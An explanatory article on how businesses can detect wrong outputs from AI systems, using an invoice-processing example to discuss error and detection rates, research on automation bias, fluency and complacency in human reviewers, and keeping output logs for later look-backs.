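# How to detect wrong outputs from AI systems in everyday business use

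## What counts as a wrong output, and what counts as a way of detecting it

Businesses use AI systems to extract data from documents, draft letters and reports, answer customers and propose decisions. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text they are given. Some of their outputs are wrong, and a wrong output usually looks as polished as a right one. Detecting wrong outputs means finding them, preferably before anyone acts on them, and estimating how many remain undetected.

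An imaginary company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An AI system turns each invoice into a payment entry with ten fields, including the supplier, invoice number, date, amount, tax, bank details and the account to charge. A clerk looks over the entries on a screen and releases them for payment. Suppose, for convenience, that 2% of the entries, or 200 a month, are wrong.

When asked how they would find the 200, the clerk or the manager who bought the system will often say "I'll notice". People who handle invoices all day do notice things such as a payment of €48,000 to the window cleaner. But "I'll notice" is a prediction about somebody's attention, and it gives the company no way to find out whether the prediction came true.

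### Wrong by what standard

A wrong output is one that fails a stated standard of correctness, whether or not anyone has noticed. Until somebody writes the standard down, two careful reviewers can disagree about whether the same output is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had eleven systems read four fields (payee, amount, date and bank) from 750 artificial cheques. Several commercial models returned every string on the cheque that looked like a date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was the extreme case, with 686 wrong dates alongside 304 right ones. The right date was nearly always among those returned. That may be good enough for someone searching an archive, but it is an error for someone paying the cheque.

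The invoice company might define an entry as correct if nine of its fields match the invoice and the tenth, the account to charge, follows the company's own accounting rules. A checker then needs a reference answer, which is an answer to judge the output against, obtained without relying on that output. For the amount, the reference answer is the figure that someone reads from the invoice before seeing the entry. A clerk who reads the entry first and then glances at the invoice to see whether it "looks right" doesn't quite have a reference answer, because they already have the entry's figure in mind. For some outputs, getting a reference answer takes a lot of work. To judge a summary of a forty-page contract, for example, a checker has to read the contract.

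The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, so it depends on what counts as one output. If each of the ten fields in an entry were wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of entries (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would contain at least one error. To bring that down to 2% of entries, each field could be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. For the invoice company, the sensible unit is the whole entry, because one wrong digit in the bank details spoils the payment even if the other nine fields are correct.

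Published figures mostly measure accuracy per value, not per document. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents using a score called F1. This is twice the number of correct values divided by the number returned plus the number expected, so it penalises both missing and surplus values. The leading systems scored roughly 96% to 99% on supply-chain and other transactional documents. The testers work for LlamaIndex, which sells one of the best-scoring systems. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) reports a best score of 97.61% on synthetic Spanish electricity bills, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. Both results look close to the 2% in the example, but the error rate per document could be much higher than the rate per value.

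It is hard to work out how much higher from the value score, because errors tend to cluster in particular documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, uses 100 documents deliberately packed with difficulties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on values but got only 59 of the documents entirely right. In one document, a system that overlooks a single instruction (a later filing replaces the earlier tables in full) can get 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. These documents are much harder than ordinary paperwork, so the 59 doesn't predict results on a business's own invoices, but it does show that a system with a high value score can still make errors in many documents.

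AI systems do worse on work that calls for accounting judgement. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set by accountants. In the 26 data-entry tasks, which involve posting vendor bills, invoices and journal entries, the best model met 58.6% of the marking criteria. Across all 160 tasks, no model got more than 2.6% fully right in all eight attempts. A typical task requires finding and reading half a dozen files, which is much more work than copying a total off an invoice. A company therefore has to measure its own error rate, which might be 2%, a fraction of that, or ten times as much, depending on its documents, the standard it applies and the unit it counts.

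### Errors that ordinary monitoring catches, and errors it doesn't

The software monitoring that companies already have covers only part of what can go wrong with an AI system. If the service goes down, responses stop and an alarm goes off. If the system returns a file that the payment software can't open, the import fails and somebody gets a message.

An error of content does not. The file opens, every field has something in it, and the something is false. In the cheque study, Patel and colleagues counted how often each system returned malformed JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs. For all five commercial systems the answer was never, in 750 cheques. Yet those systems got all four fields right on only 14.8% to 45.4% of the cheques. The models date from 2025 and the cheques were synthetic, so the percentages may say little about current products, but a monitor that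 watched only the format would have shown a perfect record for every one of them. (The smallest model in the study, even after extra training, returned malformed files 30.7% of the time. Ordinary monitoring would have caught that on the first morning.)

Entries can also have the right format and amounts and still be wrong. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) covers journal entries for crypto-asset transactions. A journal entry states which accounts a transaction changes and by how much. The models' entries rarely failed on syntax, balance or amounts. In the best of three tries, the asset quantities were right 100% of the time and the base amounts 97.8%. The best model still produced a passing entry within three tries on only 56.78% of tasks, because it picked the wrong account or left out a required line. A bookkeeping program that checks whether debits equal credits would accept many such entries.

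Documents that people hand over for editing have the same problem, and the errors accumulate. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this without reference answers by using pairs of edits that cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files again. After each pair, the document should match the original, so any difference in content is an error. Over 20 edits, three of the strongest models of early 2026 lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. The errors were few but severe, and nothing flagged them as they occurred.

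### Why a count of noticed errors says so little

Three more terms describe what a check does. Its detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that it catches. A false alarm is a correct output that it flags as wrong. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes every check and goes into use. The number of real errors that a reviewer notices is then:

errors noticed = outputs × error rate × detection rate

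If the clerk reports 20 wrong entries this month out of 10,000 outputs, and all 20 are real errors, then the error rate multiplied by the detection rate is 0.002. Many different combinations of the two rates give that product.

| Detection rate | Error rate | Wrong entries | Noticed | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 2% | 200 | 20 | 180 |
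| 5% | 4% | 400 | 20 | 380 |

In the top row, the company has an excellent system and a perfect reviewer, while in the third it pays or books 180 entries wrongly every month. The clerk reports the same 20 errors in both cases, and examining them can't show which row is true. We can conclude only that at least 20 entries were wrong, so the error rate is at least 0.2%.

A change in the number of reports doesn't by itself show whether the system has improved. If reports fall from 20 to 10, the system may have improved, or the clerk may have been busy. Reports can also rise while fewer errors escape. Suppose the company has 200 wrong entries a month and persuades the clerk to take more care, so that the detection rate rises from 10% to 50%. Reports rise from 20 to 100, and escaped errors fall from 180 to 100, but the AI system appears five times worse to a manager who sees only the reports.

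A single detection rate is also an average over different kinds of error. Suppose that 15 of the 200 wrong entries are absurd and the clerk catches all of them, while 185 are plausible (a neighbouring account code, last month's date) and the clerk catches 5. The detection rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The company then finds the cause of the absurd errors and fixes it. Next month the clerk reports 5 errors instead of 20, which makes the improvement look much larger than it is, because the number of wrong entries has only fallen from 200 to 185.

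The formula leaves out the time wasted on false alarms. If the clerk wrongly queries just 1% of the 9,800 correct entries, there will be 98 false alarms and only 20 real catches, so about five in every six queries will waste somebody's time. This gives the clerk a good reason to start querying less.

Measuring one of the two unknown rates separately solves this problem. Carefully judging a random sample of entries gives an estimate of the error rate, and slipping known errors into the clerk's queue gives an estimate of the detection rate. Without either estimate, anyone who says "I'll notice" is assuming the top row of the table, and experiments on human reviewers give little support for that assumption.

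### Six questions for any check

A monitoring mechanism is a check with answers to six questions. The table compares "I'll notice" with one possible set of answers for the invoice company.

| Question | "I'll notice" | An answer the company could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Whoever is looking at the screen | The accounts supervisor, with a named deputy |
| Which outputs? | The ones that catch the eye | Entries picked by chance from the whole week's batch |
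| Against what reference? | A feeling for what is normal | The original invoice and the accounting rules, read before the entry |
| How often? | When there is time | Every Monday |
| What result triggers action? | No answer | Any wrong bank details, or more wrong entries than a limit set in advance, stops automatic release |
| What goes on record? | At most, the errors found | Every entry checked, right or wrong, with the date, the checker and the model version |

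The "I" in "I'll notice" answers the first question only until the clerk goes on holiday, or the team grows to five and each member assumes that another is looking. People most often half-answer the last question. They list the errors found but don't record how many entries somebody examined, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

Good answers to all six questions don't guarantee a good check. The supervisor might do her check every Monday and still miss half the wrong outputs. But someone can find that out, because it's clear what she examined and what she compared it with.

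Noticing errors is probably enough for some uses. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email and reads the result before sending it sees every output and knows what the email should say. The invoice clerk has neither advantage, because the right answers are in 10,000 documents that someone else wrote.

### What NIST found when it asked practitioners

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the best recent survey of the matter, suggests that a company can't yet look up the six answers in a standard. The team wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal specialists, one for invited outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by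 theme, and the team sorted excerpts from 87 papers in the same way. The survey describes what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it.

The map has six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operational: does it keep up a consistent service across its infrastructure?
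- human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- security: is it secure against attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

A wrong amount on a payment entry belongs mainly under functionality, and a server outage mainly under operational monitoring. This is the same distinction as the one between errors of content and ordinary software failures. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

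Across all six, participants complained that they had no trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", one said. Under functionality, they listed the lack of good reference answers, which in live use tend to arrive late, are expensive or never exist. They wanted agreed thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a correction, and some didn't know what the plan was after someone found an anomaly. The report leaves open who should monitor, what they should monitor and how often. The specialists are therefore unsure about most of the questions that people skip when they say "I'll notice". A company that sets up a check will have to answer these questions itself and write down its decisions.

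Rao and colleagues also suggest that human-factors monitoring could be relatively underexplored. Their evidence is indirect. Workshop participants raised a wider range of problems there than in any other category, and the topic made up a larger share of their comments than of the papers' content. That might partly reflect who came to the workshops and which papers the team chose. Some of the participants' complaints apply directly to the clerk. One participant warned that users tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy, so a company that waits for its users to report errors is still relying on people to notice them, even if more people are looking. In the invoice company, human factors means how long the clerk looks at each entry, what she compares it with, and how her attention changes after several hundred correct entries in a row.

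## Why people miss errors in fluent AI output

The clerk in the invoice company might overlook some of the 200 wrong entries each month because she is tired or in a hurry, as in any job. Psychologists have also found four more specific reasons why people miss errors, and these can affect a reviewer who is trying hard:

- Statements that are easy to read seem truer.
- People tend to accept what an automated system tells them.
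- People watch a system less closely once it has worked steadily for a while.
- People miss rare things more often than common ones.

The four need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because each ends with the clerk releasing a wrong payment. For example, hiding that an answer came from an AI system might reduce deference, but errors would be just as rare.

### Text that reads easily seems truer

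Fluency is how easily a text reads. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether it changes what people believe. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. The statements appeared on a white background, some in colours that stood out and some in colours that were harder to read. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often than that. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so ease of reading alone must have shifted their judgement.

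The shift was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect, about 0.49 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010).

People may trust fluent text because they have learned from experience that easily processed statements tend to be true, as Unkelbach (2007) proposed in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. When he reversed that relationship in a learning phase, participants went on to judge easy statements true less often than difficult ones. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found this reversal harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast.

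If Unkelbach is right that people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth, that habit is a problem with AI output. A well-written letter used to be fair evidence that someone competent had taken care over it. A language model writes wrong letters just as well as right ones, so the quality of the writing no longer helps readers tell them apart. Readers could presumably unlearn the habit, but in the experiments they learned from examples whose truth was known, and a clerk who never hears about the errors she missed doesn't get that feedback.

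In the closest test with AI output, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read a model's answers with its explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates matched the answers' actual accuracy much less closely than the model's internal confidence did, and on multiple-choice questions the problem was mainly overconfidence. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

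Longer explanations can be harder to read, but the finding does show that a feature of the text unrelated to its accuracy can make people more confident in it. This matters most for letters, summaries and reports. It matters less for payment entries like those on the clerk's screen, which contain no prose and are equally legible whether right or wrong.

### People defer to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to miss errors it doesn't flag. At the invoice company, the clerk might accept a wrong account code because the system proposed it. If the system highlights fields it rates as doubtful, she might also check those carefully and skip a wrong amount it didn't highlight.

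The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

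People also defer to older automated systems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a quarter of cases. In about 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI systems that preferred some racial groups. Without AI advice, participants showed little bias. When the simulated system was severely biased, they followed its picks around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

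But people don't always defer to AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Both this result and the mammogram study's could hold, since someone can underuse good advice in general and still follow bad advice when unsure. The mammogram study also opened with ten correct suggestions in a row, which probably encouraged its readers to trust the rest.

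There is also some counter-evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This suggests that doctors weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they caught.

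How much people defer to AI therefore depends a good deal on the setting. A company can't assume that a detection rate from a mammogram study applies to its clerks, or that experience keeps its own staff from deferring.

### Attention falls when a system keeps working

A reviewer can miss an error because she has stopped looking closely, even if she has no opinion on whether machines are trustworthy. Researchers call this complacency.

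The classic experiment is in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants handled several flight-simulation tasks at once, doing some by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. Participants whose system was equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. The difference disappeared when monitoring the automation was a participant's only task.

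The study compared steady with changing reliability, which isn't quite the same as comparing good systems with bad ones. Still, the steady condition resembles the clerk's situation, since an invoice system with a 2% error rate behaves much the same every day. If she also answers suppliers' emails and prepares the month-end accounts between batches, she is closer to the participants who handled several tasks at once than to those who only had to watch the system.

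In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants sensibly bid less when they had seen more failures, but the adjustment was modest, since five times as many failures lowered the average bid by less than a quarter. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not the ability to spot its mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence of complacency.

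### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures, rather like baggage screeners. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did, even though the targets were no harder to see. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

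It sounds like inattention, but a perfectly alert reviewer could show something similar. Suppose that some faint oddity, such as a slightly unusual supplier name, appears in 30% of wrong entries and 1% of correct ones. How much the oddity means depends on how common errors are:

| Error rate | Wrong entries with the oddity, per 10,000 | Correct entries with the oddity, per 10,000 | Chance that an odd entry is wrong |
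|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 50 | 97% |
| 2% | 60 | 98 | 38% |
| 0.2% | 6 | 100 | 6% |

If the clerk queries an entry only when she thinks that it is more likely wrong than right, she will catch all 1,500 errors in the top row and none in the other two. Her eyesight and effort are the same in each case. She has learned, correctly, that most odd-looking entries turn out to be fine. (She would be applying the wrong threshold, though. A query takes a few minutes and a payment to the wrong account could cost thousands, so a 38% chance of an error is ample reason to query.)

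A better AI system can therefore make each remaining error harder to notice, but it can still be worth buying because fewer errors may get through overall. At the miss rates from the picture search, people would miss 350 targets in 10,000 pictures if half the pictures contained one, and 30 if only 1% did. Each target is over four times as likely to be missed in the second case, but there are far fewer of them. In general, when the error rate halves, the share of errors that the reviewer misses has to double for the same number to get through.

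The company may keep counting on the old detection rate after the system improves. A clerk who caught half the errors when the system was new and wrong 10% of the time may no longer catch half of them when it is wrong 2% of the time.

It's unclear how large the effect is for invoices. Someone searching a picture knows what the target looks like and can find it in a second or two, whereas a reviewer can spot a wrong account code only by knowing the rule and applying it. The effect probably runs in the same direction for invoices, but the 30% figure isn't reliable enough to use in calculations about them.

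### What 2,784 reviewers caught and missed

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026) describes the experiment most like the clerk's job. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked values taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions other than those from the energy it buys.) Reviewers accepted the value or flagged it as incorrect, and the rules for a correct value were at the bottom of the screen.

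The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made with the same kind of table. The reviewers were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, not accountants or emissions specialists.

Everyone saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to see whether first impressions mattered, so only the other seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven suggestions were wrong. The 2025 preprint, from which the detailed figures here come, reports how often reviewers caught each kind of error:

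| Kind of error | Share caught | A similar error in a payment entry |
|---|---|---|
| A garbled value, such as two confused digits | 82% | €1,540 entered as €1,450 |
| A real value from the wrong cell of the table | about 77% | The delivery date entered as the invoice date |
| A value that broke the definitions | 31% | A repair charged to the equipment account |

Reviewers could find a garbled or misplaced value by comparing it with the table. To find the errors that only 31% caught, they had to understand what the number was meant to represent. Seeing why one of the correct suggestions was right took some knowledge of how companies count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of reviewers accepted it. These percentages rest on very few tables, because only four of the scored suggestions were wrong. The gap between 82% and 77% therefore means little, but the drop to 31% is much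 too large to ignore.

Reviewers handled 66% to 68% of the suggestions correctly overall, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion without reading it. Their task was also easier than the clerk's. They checked one value at a time with the rules in front of them, and more than half the scored values were wrong, so they didn't have to search through hundreds of correct ones to find an error. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that speed, checking all ten fields of 10,000 invoices a month would take over 1,300 hours, or about eight full-time clerks. Reading a date off an invoice is quicker than reading an emissions table, but a single clerk who "looks over" every entry clearly isn't checking it the way these reviewers did.

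A detection rate averages over different kinds of error, so it falls when the errors that are easiest to catch are fixed. Suppose the 200 wrong invoice entries consist of 80 garbled values, 60 values from the wrong place and 60 breaches of the accounting rules. At the rates in the experiment, the clerk would catch about 130 of them, or 65%. If a new version removed three-quarters of the first two kinds, she would catch about 47 of the remaining 95, or 49%. Any effect of errors becoming rarer would be in addition to this drop.

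Beck and colleagues tested several things that might have changed how well people checked.

**A bonus didn't improve accuracy.** Half of the reviewers learned that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the reviewers may already have been doing their best. The last explanation fits the 31%, because a bonus doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the definition.

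**First impressions made no difference either.** Reviewers who began with three wrong suggestions did about as well on the other seven as those who began with three correct ones. This is weak evidence against complacency because the task was only ten screens long, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge may have been too short for fatigue to show.

**Requiring reviewers to type a correction made them flag fewer values.** Some reviewers only had to flag a wrong value, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to type accepted more wrong values but also raised fewer false alarms. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't fall. In the preprint's simple comparison, accuracy was 68% for the group that had to type and 66% for the other group, but the difference disappears in a regression that accounts for reviewers' characteristics.

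Fewer false alarms make up for more missed errors only if both mistakes do equal harm. A false alarm takes the invoice company a few minutes to check, but a missed error might lose it the payment. The company should therefore worry about a screen that discourages queries, even if accuracy stays level.

**Sceptics were more accurate.** A week before the task, 1,230 of the reviewers answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong values, though they also rejected more correct ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This is only a correlation, so something else about the sceptics might explain their results, and telling an enthusiast to be sceptical might not help.

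The experiment measures how many errors people catch when they check suggestions. It can't show whether the suggestions caused mistakes, because no group extracted the values without suggestions. People who had never seen a suggestion might have got the definitions wrong just as often.

### Would the same mistake from a person do as much harm?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors trained in AI would still be misled by its errors. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the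 other half received a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. Three blinded physicians did the marking. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

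The averages probably understate how much lower scores were on the three cases with planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the whole 11.6-point gap came from the flawed ones, where scores must have been about 23 points lower. But the comparison group had correct advice on those cases, so some of the gap may come from the help it received rather than from errors misleading the other group. Separating the two effects would require a group of doctors who had no AI advice.

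Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the more basic objection that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If a senior colleague had given the doctors the same three wrong diagnoses, they might have done just as badly. The trial would then show that people are easily misled, but nothing specific about AI.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece that tested how people respond to the same wrong information when only its stated source differs. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. The suggested mark was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly labelled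 the suggestion as coming from an AI system or a human colleague. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points from the right mark on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 if they thought an AI system had. Adjusting for region, subject and the teachers' characteristics raises the difference from 0.20 to 0.30 points, which gives the paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.4 points) and doesn't on its own rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more when the suggestion was too harsh.

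The objection comes out of this about half right. An AI label made some errors more likely to survive, so the source does matter. But the teachers who believed that a colleague had given the mark were also well off target, and the AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points to their 1.39. Most of the problem was there without any AI. (Some of it might have been there without any suggestion, since no group marked the exercise unaided.)

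It's less clear why the teachers deferred. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the AI grader's ability and responsibility, but teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. The researchers also asked about these beliefs after the marking, and they describe the analysis as suggestive. The effect appeared among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

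Teachers' general distrust of AI doesn't seem to have protected them from accepting its mistakes. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about sceptics in the emissions experiment. Beck and colleagues compared more sceptical people with less sceptical ones, whereas Megalokonomou was describing teachers as a group, who were distrustful on average and deferred anyway. The most distrustful teachers might still have corrected more mistakes than their colleagues did.

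The designs of the main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | People checking | Same error with a human label? | Group without advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | No | No |
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 people screening candidates | No | Yes |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowdworkers | No | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors | No | No |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Yes | No |

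Only the teachers' experiment can address the objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The hiring experiment shows that the AI's advice changed people's choices, but it can't show that the same advice from a recruiter would have changed them less.

The objection hardly matters to a company that wants to know how many errors get past its clerk, because an escaped error does the same harm whatever made her accept it. It matters more for choosing a remedy. Removing the AI label would help if the label were the main problem, but if the main problem is seeing any proposed answer, the reviewer needs to work out her own answer first. Researchers have begun to test other remedies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a prompt to think again, with 72 physicians trained in AI.

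### How much of this is due to fluency?

In the trial with the 44 doctors, both groups could read recommendations from the same chatbot, and the groups differed in whether the content was right. The trial didn't vary fluency, so it can't show whether fluent text makes people miss AI errors, as is commonly said. NEJM Clinician nevertheless introduced it by asking how vulnerable physicians are to "this fluency trap".

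To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to keep the content and stated source the same and change only how easy the text is to read. Reber and Schwarz did this in their colour experiment, but it dates from 1999, used one-line statements about cities and found a small effect. Steyvers and colleagues studied longer explanations, which are closer to current use, but they tested the effect of length, and participants judged how likely an answer was to be right without having to find the mistake in it.

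Some evidence suggests that AI-written text can influence people even when they aren't deferring to its source. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which the label did not make messages less persuasive. If the messages had persuaded people mainly because of who had supposedly written them, the label should have made a difference. Something in the text persuaded them, but it could as easily have been the arguments as the style. Being persuaded by a message is also different from overlooking an error in one.

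In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers. But the study didn't compare these with the same wrong answers in clumsier prose, so it can't show that good prose caused evaluators to miss the errors.

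*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical literature, also considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

The evidence that people defer even when there is no fluent text is much stronger. The radiologists saw a suggested category, the teachers saw a mark of 5 out of 10, and the clinicians with the heart readings saw a computer's diagnosis. A company therefore can't assume it is safe because its system produces rows of figures instead of prose. Fluency probably makes people defer more when they review letters and summaries, but nobody has measured how much. A simple experiment could give reviewers the same wrong summary with the same AI label, in a polished version and a clumsy one, and count how many find the error in each.

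## Keeping a log of outputs, and learning from errors found later

Reviewers miss some errors however hard they try, so the invoice company will learn of some wrong entries from a supplier, a bank or an auditor weeks after paying them. It should therefore be keeping an output log, which is a record of each output with its input, the model version and what people did with the output. The log lets the company look for similar errors, whereas the finished payment entries alone only let it correct the one that somebody complained about.

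A log helps detect errors only if someone uses it. The company can draw random samples from its complete list of outputs, see which entries people changed, and trace each error to the model version that made it. When someone discovers a new fault, the company can also do a look-back, in which it re-checks all the past outputs that might share that fault.

### What to record

| Field | For a payment entry | Use |
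|---|---|---|
| Input | The invoice file exactly as the system received it | Judging the output against the original |
| Source documents retrieved | The supplier record and accounting rules that the system looked up | Telling a misreading from a faithful copy of wrong information |
| Instructions | The wording of the prompt, or its version number | Seeing whether a change of wording changed the results |
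| Model and version | The exact identifier, as well as the product name | Comparing error rates before and after an update |
| Output | All ten fields as the system proposed them | Keeping the evidence of errors that people later corrected |
| Human edits | Each changed field, with the old and new values | Showing what reviewers change, and how often |
| Who accepted it, and when | The clerk's user name and the time | Asking the right person, and spotting batches that went through too quickly |
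| Identifier of the business record | The payment number in the accounts | Getting from the output to the money, and back |

The original output is easy to lose. If the clerk corrects an account code directly in the accounting software, the new value may overwrite the old one. The accounts are then right, but the company has no record that the system made a mistake or that the clerk caught it.

Logging the retrieved documents matters because the model isn't always at fault. Suppose an entry has an old bank account number. If the supplier record the system looked up was out of date, the model copied the number correctly, and switching to a better model won't fix the error.

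A review of an Australian welfare system shows how hard it is to reconstruct decisions without good records. The system applies fixed rules to penalise people on income support who don't meet their obligations, and it isn't generative AI. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), staff had to reverse-engineer the software and related records to work out how it had handled an individual case. Two faults dating from its launch in 2018 went undetected for more than five years. Together with a third, which staff introduced while trying to fix one of the first two, they affected at least 1,326 people. The reviewers largely blamed the lack of any documented path from the law to the system's rules, which is a bigger gap than a missing log. (The first edition of the same review contained AI errors of its own.)

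### One complaint and 340 credit notes

A credit note reduces what a customer owes, for example because the customer returned some goods. In week nine, a supplier calls the invoice company to say that the company has booked a €400 credit note as an invoice. The company paid €400 extra instead of deducting €400 from its next payment, so it overpaid by €800. The clerk corrects the entry. Without a log, the company would probably do nothing more about the error.

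With a log, the accounts supervisor can look up the payment number and open the file that the system read. She sees that the system proposed "invoice" and that the clerk accepted it unchanged. She also sees that the current model version came into use at the start of week four. It has handled about 12,000 documents since then.

Next, she has to find the other credit notes. She searches the input documents for phrases such as "credit note" and "credit memo" and for negative totals, because a search for entries that the system labelled as credit notes would mostly find the ones it got right. She finds 340 documents. There could be a few more, since some scans may have no searchable text.

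Someone then re-checks all 340, reading each original before opening the entry. At five minutes each, this takes about 28 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 12,000 documents. Suppose 40 of the 340 are wrong, and the clerk had corrected 6 of those before payment. If the 34 that went through average €400, the company has €27,200 to recover. It has also learned that the clerk catches about 15% of errors of this kind.

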